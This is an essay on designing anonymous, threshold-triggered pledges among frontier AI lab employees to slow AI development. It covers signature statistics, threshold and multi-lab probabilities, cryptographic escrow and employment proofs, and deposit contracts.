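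The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,224 a day later. By 2 August it had 1,324, including that of Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In a launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list, 867 people gave a name and 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Of these signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other companies. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

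Meta's staff had less encouragement. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. So 62 signatures from Meta may reflect stronger feeling than the same number from Anthropic. They are also evidence against the fear, raised in the debate over the $500 contract, that Meta's engineers would never sign anything.

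The signers disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

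The US government was not immediately persuaded. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Four days later, the heads of the largest labs moved closer to the letter's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every lab, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did.

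On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the parties set their first deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

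Audits could help show whether a lab had really slowed down, but they are only part of what the letter requested. It is also hard to say how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter appeared, and Jacob Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay.

### What share of staff signed

Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

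| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's totals depend on what users choose to list, so they can include contractors and former employees, and omit employees without a profile. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. A search for "OpenAI" also finds an employee of the OpenAI Foundation, and may count people twice if the name also appears beside their comments.

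Google's 1.9% has a larger problem and is not a reliable figure for either DeepMind or Google. Mowshowitz takes 10,219 to be the size of DeepMind, but the signatures come from anywhere in Google, including its cloud division, and Google as a whole has many times more employees.

Errors like these could decide whether a pledge takes effect. If the threshold had been 10% of LinkedIn's total, Anthropic would have been 11 signatures short. But if a fifth of the people in that total were contractors or former employees, the true share would have been about 12%, enough for the pledge to take effect.

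Even the highest of these shares is low for a letter that asked signers to give up nothing. If one signer in ten would stop work for a month, that would be about 55 people at Anthropic, 35 at OpenAI and 20 at Google. A threshold of 50 at each company would be met only at Anthropic, and the $500 contract's threshold of 90% of engineers looks unattainable at every company.

The letter could understate support for a stoppage, since some employees may not have heard of the letter on the first day and others may have thought it too weak to sign. High participation is also possible, as 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a threat to leave in 2023, though they were protecting their equity and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Where employees lack incentives like those, organisers should probably start with thresholds in the dozens.

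### Who belongs in the pool

Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" include chief scientists, a recruiter, a public-sector account executive and a content producer. This mix of jobs didn't weaken the letter, because anyone can ask a government for something, but it makes the list a poor guide to how much a stoppage would slow a lab. At least five OpenAI signers gave job titles that mention pretraining, but hundreds of people gave only their employer's name or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers many kinds of work.

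Who counts depends on the pledged action. A simple test is whether a person could carry it out and whether the lab would notice if they did.

| Group | Joint statement | Stopping work on new models |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers** | Count | Count if they direct or do the work |
| **Safety staff** | Count | Leave out if they would carry on working |
| **Contractors** | Count separately | Count if they do the work and the lab couldn't quickly replace them |
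| **Former employees** | Count separately | Leave out |
| **Founders and chief executives** | Count separately | Leave out if they run the lab |

Safety staff are the most likely to be miscounted, because the May 2026 pledge lets signers keep doing safety work. If 120 of 200 signers already do only safety work, just 80 people will stop work when the pledge takes effect, although those 80 may have been counting on 200. Organisers could welcome safety staff as signers but base the threshold only on signers who have other work to stop.

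Managers lend a pledge authority, and their absence would disrupt more than their own work. They can also make their teams feel obliged to sign, so they shouldn't be able to see who has signed. Founders who run a lab don't need a pledge among its employees. When several of them signed the July letter, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The founders would reply that a lab that stops alone loses to its rivals, but solving that problem requires an agreement between companies.

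Former employees can't withhold work they no longer do. Sutskever helped found OpenAI but has since left, so its current staff couldn't use his signature to judge how many of them would stop work. People like him could sign a separate list of supporters, serve on a panel that rules on red lines, or help pay signers who lose their jobs.

### How high to set the threshold

A high threshold protects signers, because a lab can dismiss ten people far more easily than 300. It also ensures nobody gives up pay for a stoppage too small to matter. However, fewer pledges will reach a high threshold. A low threshold can also cause a pledge to fail, because cautious people won't sign if they might have to act in a small group.

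The figures below are for an imaginary lab with 1,000 researchers.

| Threshold | Researchers willing to sign at that threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | Fails |
| 100 | 80 | Fails |
| 200 | 230 | Succeeds |
| 400 | 310 | Fails |

With a threshold of 50, only the boldest employees sign. At 200, many more feel safe enough to sign, and the pledge succeeds. At 400, even more sign, but fewer than the 400 needed. An organiser who saw the pledge fail at 100 might lower the threshold to 50, which would make things worse because fewer people would feel safe signing.

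Organisers don't know these numbers in advance, though the survey in the May 2026 proposal could help estimate them. Alternatively, each signer could name the smallest group they would act with, and the pledge would take effect for the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met. At this lab, at least 230 people would act, without anyone having to guess that 200 was the right threshold. This approach is more complicated, and a person could appear supportive by naming a minimum that the group will never reach, such as 900.

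### Seven labs at once

The May 2026 pledge takes effect only if enough people sign at each of seven labs. If each lab has a 70% chance of reaching its threshold, independent of the others, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. For the whole pledge to have a 50% chance, each lab would need about a 91% chance.

The threshold is much easier to meet if it requires only some of the labs. The chance that at least four of the seven succeed is about 87%. But those four could be Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in which case the leading labs would carry on. A more useful rule might require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plus any two of the others.

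Labs don't really move independently. Employees everywhere read about the Hugging Face break-in, and people at one lab notice when their friends at another sign something. Lab leaders also influence each other. On 12 September, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for pacing within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

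Suppose there is a 60% chance of events that alarm people at every lab. Each lab has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold if these events happen and a 40% chance if they don't, so each lab's overall chance is still 70%.

| Labs that must reach their thresholds | Labs independent | Labs affected by the same events | Labs always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 8% | 29% | 70% |
| The three leading labs and any two others | 31% | 45% | 70% |
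| At least four | 87% | 71% | 70% |

Shared events make the strictest rule more than three times as likely to succeed, because the seven labs then tend to succeed together. They make the loosest rule less likely to succeed, because the labs also tend to fail together. Organisers who want all seven labs should therefore be ready to launch soon after alarming news, when people at all of them are paying attention.

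The labs also probably have different chances of succeeding. If six have an 80% chance and the seventh has a 5% chance, the average is still close to 70%, but the chance that all seven succeed is only 1.3%. Dropping the seventh lab raises it to 26%, so one very reluctant lab lowers the chance more than moderate doubts about the other six.

### Which labs to include

A reluctant lab left out of the pledge can catch up if it keeps working while the others stop. The commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* who put the least trustworthy labs two to five months behind used scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading model scored 160, Meta's best 155 and xAI's best 154. The commenter expected leading scores to rise by 13.6 points a year, so a gap of five or six points equals about four or five months. The gap is smaller if the trailing lab has improved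 since its last release.

Suppose the leading labs stop completely and the others continue at their usual pace. The table shows how much this would delay the most advanced AI and where the leading labs would be when they restarted.

| Length of stoppage | Other labs are 2 months behind | Other labs are 5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Delay of 2 months, leaders restart 1 month behind | Delay of 3 months, leaders restart 2 months ahead |
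| 12 months | Delay of 2 months, leaders restart 10 months behind | Delay of 5 months, leaders restart 7 months behind |

A stoppage gains no more time than the lead that the participating labs have over the best lab that doesn't join. After that, the labs that kept working take the lead, and they may be less careful. So a year-long stoppage needs almost every serious competitor to join, while a three-month one may not. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

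This may underestimate the gain if the trailing labs depend on the leaders. Some developers use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and they would have less to copy if the leading labs released nothing new for a year. But a walkout by a few hundred people wouldn't stop a lab completely, so the real delay could be shorter than the one in the table.

Meta has the strongest case for inclusion among the disputed labs. Its 62 signers and its chief scientist's support suggest that a modest threshold is possible there. The evidence on xAI is conflicting. None of its staff signed the July letter, but Musk later endorsed pacing and the company signed the White House agreement. Its employees may have been unconcerned in July or afraid to contradict Musk, and it's impossible to tell which from the missing signatures alone.

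The letter provides no evidence about Chinese researchers, because it was addressed to the US government. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Including Alibaba and DeepSeek would give employees who face government scrutiny a veto over everyone else's pledge. Leaving them out raises the question the economist Christian Catalini asked about the letter: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

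One answer is that the leading labs don't need China to wait if they stop for less time than their lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A pledge could leave out the Chinese labs, stop work for two or three months, and let signers return early if a lab outside the pledge overtook theirs. This answer doesn't cover a year-long stoppage, which would probably require governments to reach an agreement first.

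### Deadlines, withdrawals and job changes

A signature from last year may not show what someone would do today. A deadline limits this problem and gives people a reason to decide, but a pledge that is ten signatures short at its deadline has to start again. In the Purdue crowdfunding experiment, some students waited until the last seconds and contributed too late.

Each signature could also expire after six months unless the signer renews it. If 30 people sign each month and nobody renews, the total will never exceed 180. Without expiry, it would pass 200 in the seventh month, even if the first signers had lost interest. Renewals help distinguish lasting support from a reaction to a week of bad news.

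Signers need a way to withdraw, because people have children, fall ill or change their minds. But if they can withdraw at any moment, the total can collapse just as it approaches the threshold. The organisers could require 14 days' notice, so that someone who asks to leave on Monday is still bound if the pledge takes effect on Friday. They could instead give everyone a week to confirm after the threshold is met, and go ahead only if enough people do. Confirmation keeps signers from acting on an outdated count, but it also lets each of them back out and leave the others to act. Notice is better for a short stoppage, but many people would probably insist on confirmation before resigning.

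Researchers also change jobs often. Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and announced his departure six weeks later. Under the May 2026 proposal, people are expected to revoke their pledge when they leave the lab where they signed. If someone moves to another lab on the list, the organisers could transfer the signature after confirming the new job. Even with a transfer, the move can stop a pledge from taking effect. A lab with 203 signers and a threshold of 200 falls short if four of them leave for a rival, although the total across all labs hasn't changed.

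If signers stop counting when they leave the pool, an employer could keep the pledge below its threshold by dismissing a few of them or moving them to jobs outside the pool. To guard against this, the pledge could keep counting them for 90 days after they leave. A pledge that also has a red line should state when the organisers take the count. If 200 people have signed by March but only 180 remain when the lab crosses the line in October, signers need to know in advance whether they are still bound.

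### Whether to show a running count

Public totals for each lab, as in the May 2026 proposal, warn signers when the pledge is close to taking effect and encourage people who are waiting for others to sign first. But a small total can discourage them, as slow starts did at Purdue. A large total helps the employer, because a lab that sees 190 of the 200 signatures needed knows that it only has to deter the next ten people or persuade a few signers to withdraw. Totals for small teams can also help managers guess who has signed.

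The July letter's organisers collected signatures before they published it, so the first total most people saw was 1,134, or 86% of the total by 2 August. A pledge could also avoid a slow start in public by keeping its total private until it reached half the threshold, so that undecided employees would never see a count as low as 12.

After that, the organisers could publish a range once a month, such as "100 to 150", rather than an exact figure every day. Signers would have less warning that the threshold was close, so the pledge should give them a few weeks after the threshold is met before they have to act.

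## Verifying signers while keeping their names secret

A total of 190 signatures means little if half of them may be fake, and it endangers the real signers if their employer can find out who they are. A pledge that hides names until enough people have signed has four requirements:

- Only real employees of the lab can sign.
- Each of them can sign only once.
- Nobody learns the names early.
- The organisers can recover the names, or at least contact details, when the trigger is met.

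Organisers who collect names can easily check who is signing and remove duplicates, but the list could leak. Collecting no names avoids this risk, but then organisers can't identify signers to call on them. Secrecy matters to many lab employees, including the anonymous signers of "Pacing the Frontier".

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", whose organisers had to check anonymous signatures. Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter's request that the leaders of both companies "put aside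 their differences and stand together" to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

The signers believed the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). They were therefore trying to create common knowledge across the two companies.

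The Decoder's early count was nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* later reported 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total close to a thousand.

The companies did not hold out together. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and two of its researchers publicly criticised the deal. Google signed the deal that Alex Turner had campaigned against. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The letter's signers had not promised to do anything if their request failed.

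Signers could hide their names from the public, but they had to show the organisers where they worked. According to the letter's website, they could do this with a work email address, a Google Form or other proof of employment. One person reviewed the submissions, and the organisers deleted anonymous signers' data within 24 hours. They also logged a false signature and some duplicates.

With a single reviewer, fewer people could leak a name, but nobody else could catch mistakes. Deletion meant that a hacker or a court could obtain only the names of the most recent anonymous signers. Deletion suits a letter because its signers have nothing more to do once it is public.

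Organisers still need signers' details after people sign. If they deleted the details of 200 people who had promised to stop work, they could announce that the pledge had reached its threshold, but they couldn't ask those people to confirm, put them in touch with each other or find out who had kept working. Deletion also makes duplicates harder to catch, since someone who signed anonymously on Monday could sign again on Wednesday.

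If organisers stored only a scrambled version of each work address, called a hash, they would hide very little from the employer. A lab has a list of all its employees' addresses and could hash each one in the same way until it found a match.

### A trusted escrow agent

The simplest way to keep names for later is to give them to an escrow agent. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) sets out rules for such an agent, mainly for victims of sexual harassment. A victim may be afraid to be the first to accuse a powerful person, but willing to be one of several. So the victim leaves a complaint with the agent, who forwards it to the authorities only if somebody else accuses the same person.

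The agent must preserve each complaint, keep it confidential, check whether it matches another, and forward the matching complaints to the agreed recipient.

Ayres and Unkovic would have the agent check that people have access to a university email address, and let the agent reject complaints made in bad faith. They also want the agent to be legally separate from the university or employer, which might otherwise press the agent to search the complaints for evidence of other misconduct. Separation matters even more for a pledge, because the signers are hiding their names from their employer.

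They also lean towards banning withdrawals for a year or two, so that people can't submit a complaint just to see whether it matches another and then take it back. This rule fits a pledge less well, because signers who can see a public total have less need to test the system this way, and few researchers would want to bind themselves for two years.

In one of Ayres and Unkovic's simulations, nearly three quarters of the complaints in escrow went unmatched, even though two were enough for release. A pledge may also never reach its threshold, so the agreement should set a date on which the agent must destroy the names if the threshold has not been met.

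An agent who can read the names might lose them to a hacker, have to give them to a court, or sell them. A lab facing a walkout might pay a lot for the list, because it would then know whom to buy off.

Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Callisto* that when a US organisation receives a legal demand for encrypted data, it must decrypt the data and hand it over if any of its employees has the key. The data is generally safe from such demands only if nobody can decrypt it or if the law protects it, as it does when clients seek advice from a lawyer.

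Attorney-client privilege might not protect the names if a law firm acts as the escrow agent, because a court might decide that people who sent their names to the firm to join a walkout were not seeking legal advice. They would have a stronger claim to privilege if the firm was also advising them on their contracts, equity and visas.

### Splitting the key among trustees

The organisers can reduce these risks by encrypting the list of names and dividing the key among several trustees, using Shamir secret sharing, so that no single person can read it.

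Suppose the key is the number 5, and any three of five trustees should be able to recover it. The organisers pick two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and use them to make a formula:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

They work out the formula for each trustee, divide the result by 17 and keep only the remainder. That remainder is the trustee's share.

| Trustee (x) | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share |
|---|---|---|
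| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

To recover the key, trustees 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results:

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39

Dividing 39 by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the key. Other groups of three use different multipliers, which anyone can calculate from the trustees' numbers. For trustees 1, 2 and 4, the multipliers are 14, −2 and 6, so the sum is 226 and the remainder is again 5.

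Two trustees who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. Trustees 1 and 2, for example, can work out only that the key is the remainder when 24 plus trustee 3's share is divided by 17. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key. They could try all 17 keys in this small example, but Callisto, a reporting service for survivors of sexual assault, uses a 78-digit number in place of 17.

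The number of trustees needed to recover the names affects both the risk of leaking them and the risk of losing them. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of leaking a share and a 10% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Who can open the list | Chance that the names leak early | Chance that nobody can recover them |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole key | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five trustees | 0.1% | 0.9% |
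| All five trustees together | Less than one in a million | 41% |

A three-of-five arrangement is much safer than a single agent on both counts, but only if the trustees are independent. Five non-profits in one country could all receive the same legal demand. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, suggest choosing organisations with different managements, in different places and political systems. Rajan and colleagues object that people find it hard to trust a group like this because it is unclear whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

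The trustees also have to be honest about the number of signatures. Any three of them could open the list after 50 people had signed, because the mathematics requires only that three trustees agree, regardless of how many employees have joined.

### What a pledge can borrow from Callisto

Callisto's system releases information only when two survivors name the same attacker. Arun and colleagues report that an early version ran at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before a report fell from 11 months to 4. These figures don't show how much of the difference the system caused, since survivors who visit such a website may already be more inclined to report.

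The early version depended on one trusted organisation. Rajan and colleagues describe a later design that needs much less trust:

1. A user enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or social media account.
2. The user's browser and Callisto's key servers together turn this into a long, random-looking number. Everyone who names the same person gets the same number, but the servers never see the name.
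3. The browser uses the number to define a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a key that opens the report.
4. The browser sends Callisto one point on the line, a different one for each user. One point doesn't reveal the line, but two do, and so they reveal the key.
5. When two reports match, outside lawyers open them and contact each user separately to discuss what to do.

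A pledge couldn't simply copy this design. Callisto's lines are hard to calculate because an outsider doesn't know whom a user has named. But everyone would know which pledge the signers had joined, so anyone with access to the key servers could calculate the line without waiting for a second signature, leaving only the lawyers' own encryption to protect the names.

Alternatively, each verified employee could get a share of a random key, using a formula that needs 200 shares instead of two. Employees would hand in their shares when they signed, and nobody could open the list before the 200th signature, even if every trustee wanted to. But the person who created the shares would have to destroy the original key, and signers who withdrew couldn't take back shares that someone had already copied. People would also still have to judge whether a lab had crossed a red line. For most pledges, a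 few trustees who check the signatures and wait for the adjudicator's ruling would be more practical.

A pledge could copy Callisto's last step with little change. The trustees would contact signers privately once the pledge reached its threshold and publish names only after they had confirmed.

Callisto always needs two reports, but Arun and colleagues' system lets each person choose a threshold. Signers of a pledge could do the same. If three people choose 2, 3 and 5, the system reveals nobody. If a fourth person then chooses 3, it reveals everyone except the person who chose 5. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone who accuses an employer might want a threshold of 50, or even 5,000.

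Rajan and colleagues thought it unreasonable to ask people in distress to choose such a number. Researchers considering a pledge would find it easier and have more reason to care which number they chose. Pledges are more like petitions than accusations, because everyone signs the same text. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) cites a University of Newcastle paper on "threshold secret petitions".

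### Proving employment without giving a name

Splitting a key protects the names after people sign, but someone still has to check that the signers are employees. Callisto Vault, the organisation's current service, accepts anyone with an active email address at a US college, according to Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*. Email addresses are easy to check but usually contain the person's name.

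*Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) proposes group signatures instead. A registrar checks each person's identity once, and the system issues that person a private signing key. Others can then confirm that a member signed something, but not which member. If enough of the system's servers cooperate, they can trace a signature to a name. The servers can also detect when two encrypted entries came from the same person, without decrypting either.

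Group signatures meet all four requirements, but the registrar knows who has registered, and registering suggests that a person is thinking of signing. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend that people register long before they need the system, and suggest that a company could ask new employees to do so. Their system also files dummy entries at random times to hide the real ones. A lab is unlikely to help its staff register for a pledge against it, so organisers might instead use the same registration for anonymous staff surveys. Others could then infer little about a person's plans from their registration.

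A zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, could make a registrar unnecessary. It can work with email because companies' mail servers usually add a digital signature to outgoing messages. Anyone can check the signature using a public key that the company publishes.

1. An employee finds a message sent from their work account to a personal one, and opens it on a personal computer.
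2. Software on that computer confirms that the company's signature is valid and that the sender's address belongs to the lab.
3. The software produces a short proof that both checks succeeded. The organisers receive only the proof, and never see the message or the address.

The open-source project ZK Email provides tools for making such proofs. StealthNote, an anonymous message board for employees, uses a similar proof based on the signed record that Google creates when someone logs in with a work account.

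This shows that a signer has an account at the lab, but an employee could make several proofs and sign several times. To prevent this, the software could turn each address into a tag that is always the same for that address. The lab could then work out every employee's tag, unless the calculation included a secret held by independent servers, as in Callisto.

The organisers would also need a way to recover the names. Each signer could encrypt their address so that any three of five trustees together could decrypt it, and the proof could confirm that the encrypted address matched the one in the message. This design would meet all four requirements, but few signers could check the software themselves, so most would have to trust experts who had checked it.

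A company account also shows little about a person's job. A Google address could belong to a DeepMind researcher or to someone who sells advertising. Contractors may have addresses too, and an old message could come from someone who has since left. The organisers could require a message from the last 30 days, but if only pretraining researchers count towards the threshold, someone will still have to check each signer's job.

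### How an employer could find the names

An employer could expose the signers by adding enough fake signatures to trigger publication. Suppose a pledge publishes its signers' names once it reaches 200 signatures, and it has 185. If the lab adds 15 fake signatures, it learns the names of 185 employees, each of whom had agreed to be named only if 199 colleagues also signed.

Kuykendall and colleagues found a similar weakness in Callisto, where a dishonest user could invent extra accusers and expose a genuine report to the lawyers. Checking work email addresses would not protect a pledge from the lab itself, because the lab runs the mail server and can create as many valid accounts as it wants. Organisers would need evidence that the lab doesn't control, such as papers or a public profile from before the pledge began.

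A lab could also ask loyal employees to sign. Kuykendall and colleagues concede that cryptography can't stop an accused person from getting two friends to file false accusations. They rely on the friends' fear of being punished, since the friends' names would also be revealed. That fear would deter fewer people in a pledge, because an employee who signs at a manager's request and then stays at work may well have broken no law and would probably please the manager.

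Checking people again before publishing anything gives better protection. When the pledge reaches its threshold, the trustees could open the list privately and speak to every signer. At 15 minutes each, 200 conversations would take 50 hours. A few questions about each person's work would catch many invented researchers. They wouldn't catch real employees who are loyal to the lab, so the trustees could also require a margin above the threshold, for example by publishing the names only if 230 people confirm.

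A lab may be able to identify signers without an attack if the published totals are too detailed. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a professor at Yale Law School might work out exactly who had complained if the school's total rose by one soon after an incident, but would learn very little from the same rise in a total for all of Yale University. They recommend publishing totals on fixed dates. A manager at a lab could likewise work out who had signed if a team's total rose from three to four the day after an argument. If all eight members of a team sign, the total identifies every one of them. Publishing the total for the whole lab as a monthly range avoids most of these problems.

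Checking that a signer is an employee can expose them too. If organisers send a confirmation code to a work address, the lab can search its mail server to see who received one. It could also use the codes to sign the pledge in employees' names. Organisers could write to every employee so that receiving a message wouldn't identify someone as a signer, but the lab could still read the codes or block the messages.

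A zero-knowledge proof leaves less of a trail if it is based on an ordinary message from before the pledge, because the employee doesn't have to send anything new from the work account. Signers would also need to use their own devices and internet connections. Arun and colleagues assume that people will use a tool such as Tor, which hides where a connection comes from.

### Platforms for anonymous pledges

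Several groups have built websites for conditional promises. The Point, a general platform for collective action, raised millions of dollars but couldn't find a way to make money, and eventually became the discount company Groupon. Smaller projects such as EnsureDone and CollAction have attracted few users. Some academic pledges have hidden signers' names until enough researchers signed.

Spartacus is the platform closest to what lab employees would need. It hides participants' names until a campaign reaches its threshold, then reveals them all at once. On the funding site Manifund, Spartacus founder Jordan Braunstein gave the example of a software engineer at a large AI company who worries about dangerous features in the next release. The engineer secretly collects provisional commitments from colleagues, who reveal their names only once enough have committed. They then join a group chat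 to plan what to do, a much smaller step than a walkout.

Braunstein and a collaborator received $34,000 in grants and launched a first version in June 2024. An earlier prototype had shown that most users wouldn't trust a system whose administrator could see their contact details before a campaign succeeded. One commenter urged the team to use zero-knowledge cryptography so that the people running the platform would not know who supported what. Braunstein replied that neither of them had the expertise, and that it was too early to commit to one kind of security because they didn't yet know what users wanted. Another commenter expected that people with a lot to lose would be hard to win over and that many groups with less at stake would simply text each other.

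The platform struggled to find users. In a 2026 update on Manifund, Braunstein wrote that attempts to set up pilots with unions and non-profits had stalled, and that small trials rarely reached their thresholds. The original collaborator left in early 2025, and a replacement disappeared without warning in January 2026. Braunstein also found it hardest to help the campaigns with the most to gain, because their opportunity to act was often brief and outsiders couldn't predict it.

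Stronger cryptography would not have solved most of these problems. Lab employees have more reason to demand it than participants in a typical campaign, because they have more to lose. But organisers who want to launch soon after alarming news would need to have their trustees, software and proof of employment ready beforehand.

By spring 2026 Spartacus had eight to ten weeks of money left. Braunstein had recruited a new technical lead, refocused the project on AI safety and planned to relaunch it in early summer. Nine organisations had signed non-binding letters saying they would try the platform if it received funding. One of them, EANYC, wanted to use it for AI safety pledges, and another was a union local at Columbia University. None of the nine represented employees of a frontier lab.

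## Making the promise costly to break

Suppose 230 people have pledged to stop work for three months if at least 200 sign, and on Friday the trustees announce that the pledge has taken effect. When they signed, many may have seen only a 10% chance of having to stop, so losing $250,000 in pay had an expected cost of $25,000. After the announcement, the expected cost of keeping the pledge is the full $250,000. Thirty people could stay at work without bringing the total below 200, and everyone can hope to be one of them.

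The lab may also spend the weekend making counter-offers, as Alex Turner feared Google would. Besides money, it can offer signers a good excuse to stay, such as a transfer to a safety team. Even people who signed in good faith may then change their minds.

### What makes a promise binding

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer says he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

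A signature alone doesn't bind the signer to a pledge, just as the buyer's refusal isn't binding without the bet. The pledge becomes binding only if breaking it would leave the signer worse off than keeping it.

The seller can undermine the bet by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A lab could more simply repay whatever a signer forfeits. A $100,000 deposit therefore adds $100,000 to the price of buying off a signer but doesn't prevent it.

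A red-line pledge is a threat to the employer and a promise to colleagues. If the lab crosses the line, the threat has failed, and Schelling points out that both sides then have an interest in undoing it. The lab wants to keep its researcher, and the researcher wants to keep the job. If they quietly agree to forget the pledge, only the other signers lose, so only the other signers should be able to release anyone from it. For example, the pledge could let two thirds of signers vote to release everyone, but let no one withdraw on their own once the lab has crossed the line.

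### Why courts can't do much

Companies have what Schelling calls the "right to be sued". A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't hold it to its word. Lab employees similarly have trouble holding each other to their pledges.

A court is unlikely to order someone to resign or refuse work, because judges are generally reluctant to tell people whom they must or mustn't work for. An order to refuse certain projects would also be difficult to supervise, and might conflict with the signer's employment contract. Judges usually award money when someone breaks a contract, but they would find it hard to say how much the other signers lost because one colleague stayed.

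With a deposit, the escrow agent already has the money, so the other signers don't need to sue someone who stays at work. A person who thinks the agent was wrong to keep their deposit has to sue to get it back. They might win, since courts sometimes refuse to enforce a payment that looks more like a punishment than compensation. Organisers would need legal advice on the amount and the wording before accepting any money.

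### The terms of a deposit

Whoever holds the deposits must be willing to refuse requests for leniency. Schelling imagines institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A company that runs many deposit contracts comes closer to this than a friend of the signers would, because if it lets one customer off, others will ask for the same. Commercial services such as stickK and WayBetter already hold deposits for people who want to change their habits, according to *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change*.

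The contract must also define what signers have to do in terms the agent can check. A resignation is easy to confirm, but someone could resign, collect the deposit and join a rival lab a week later. To prevent this, the agent could return half the deposit on resignation and the rest after six months without paid work on frontier models. For a stoppage, the agent could ask for leave records or a manager's letter about unauthorised absence. Refusing a project is the hardest action to verify, because often only the signer's team can see it. If the lab dismisses signers before they can act, they should get their full deposit back.

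The agent shouldn't keep forfeited money, since it would then profit from deciding that people had broken their promise. The money could go to a charity or to the signers who acted. If it went to those signers, and 40 of 200 signers each forfeited $50,000, the other 160 would get $12,500 each. That would help a little with lost pay, but signers would also profit when their colleagues backed out.

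### Deposits in practice

The best evidence on deposits comes from people trying to give up smoking. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment with a bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. Marketers approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group a savings account that paid no interest. Clients put in at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar, and most could add more at a collector's weekly visits. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity.

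Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) accepted. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Even so, 54 of the 83 failed the test or didn't take it. Before the offer, 74% of the 83 had said they would quit within six months. Lab employees may be just as mistaken about what they will do when a pledge takes effect.

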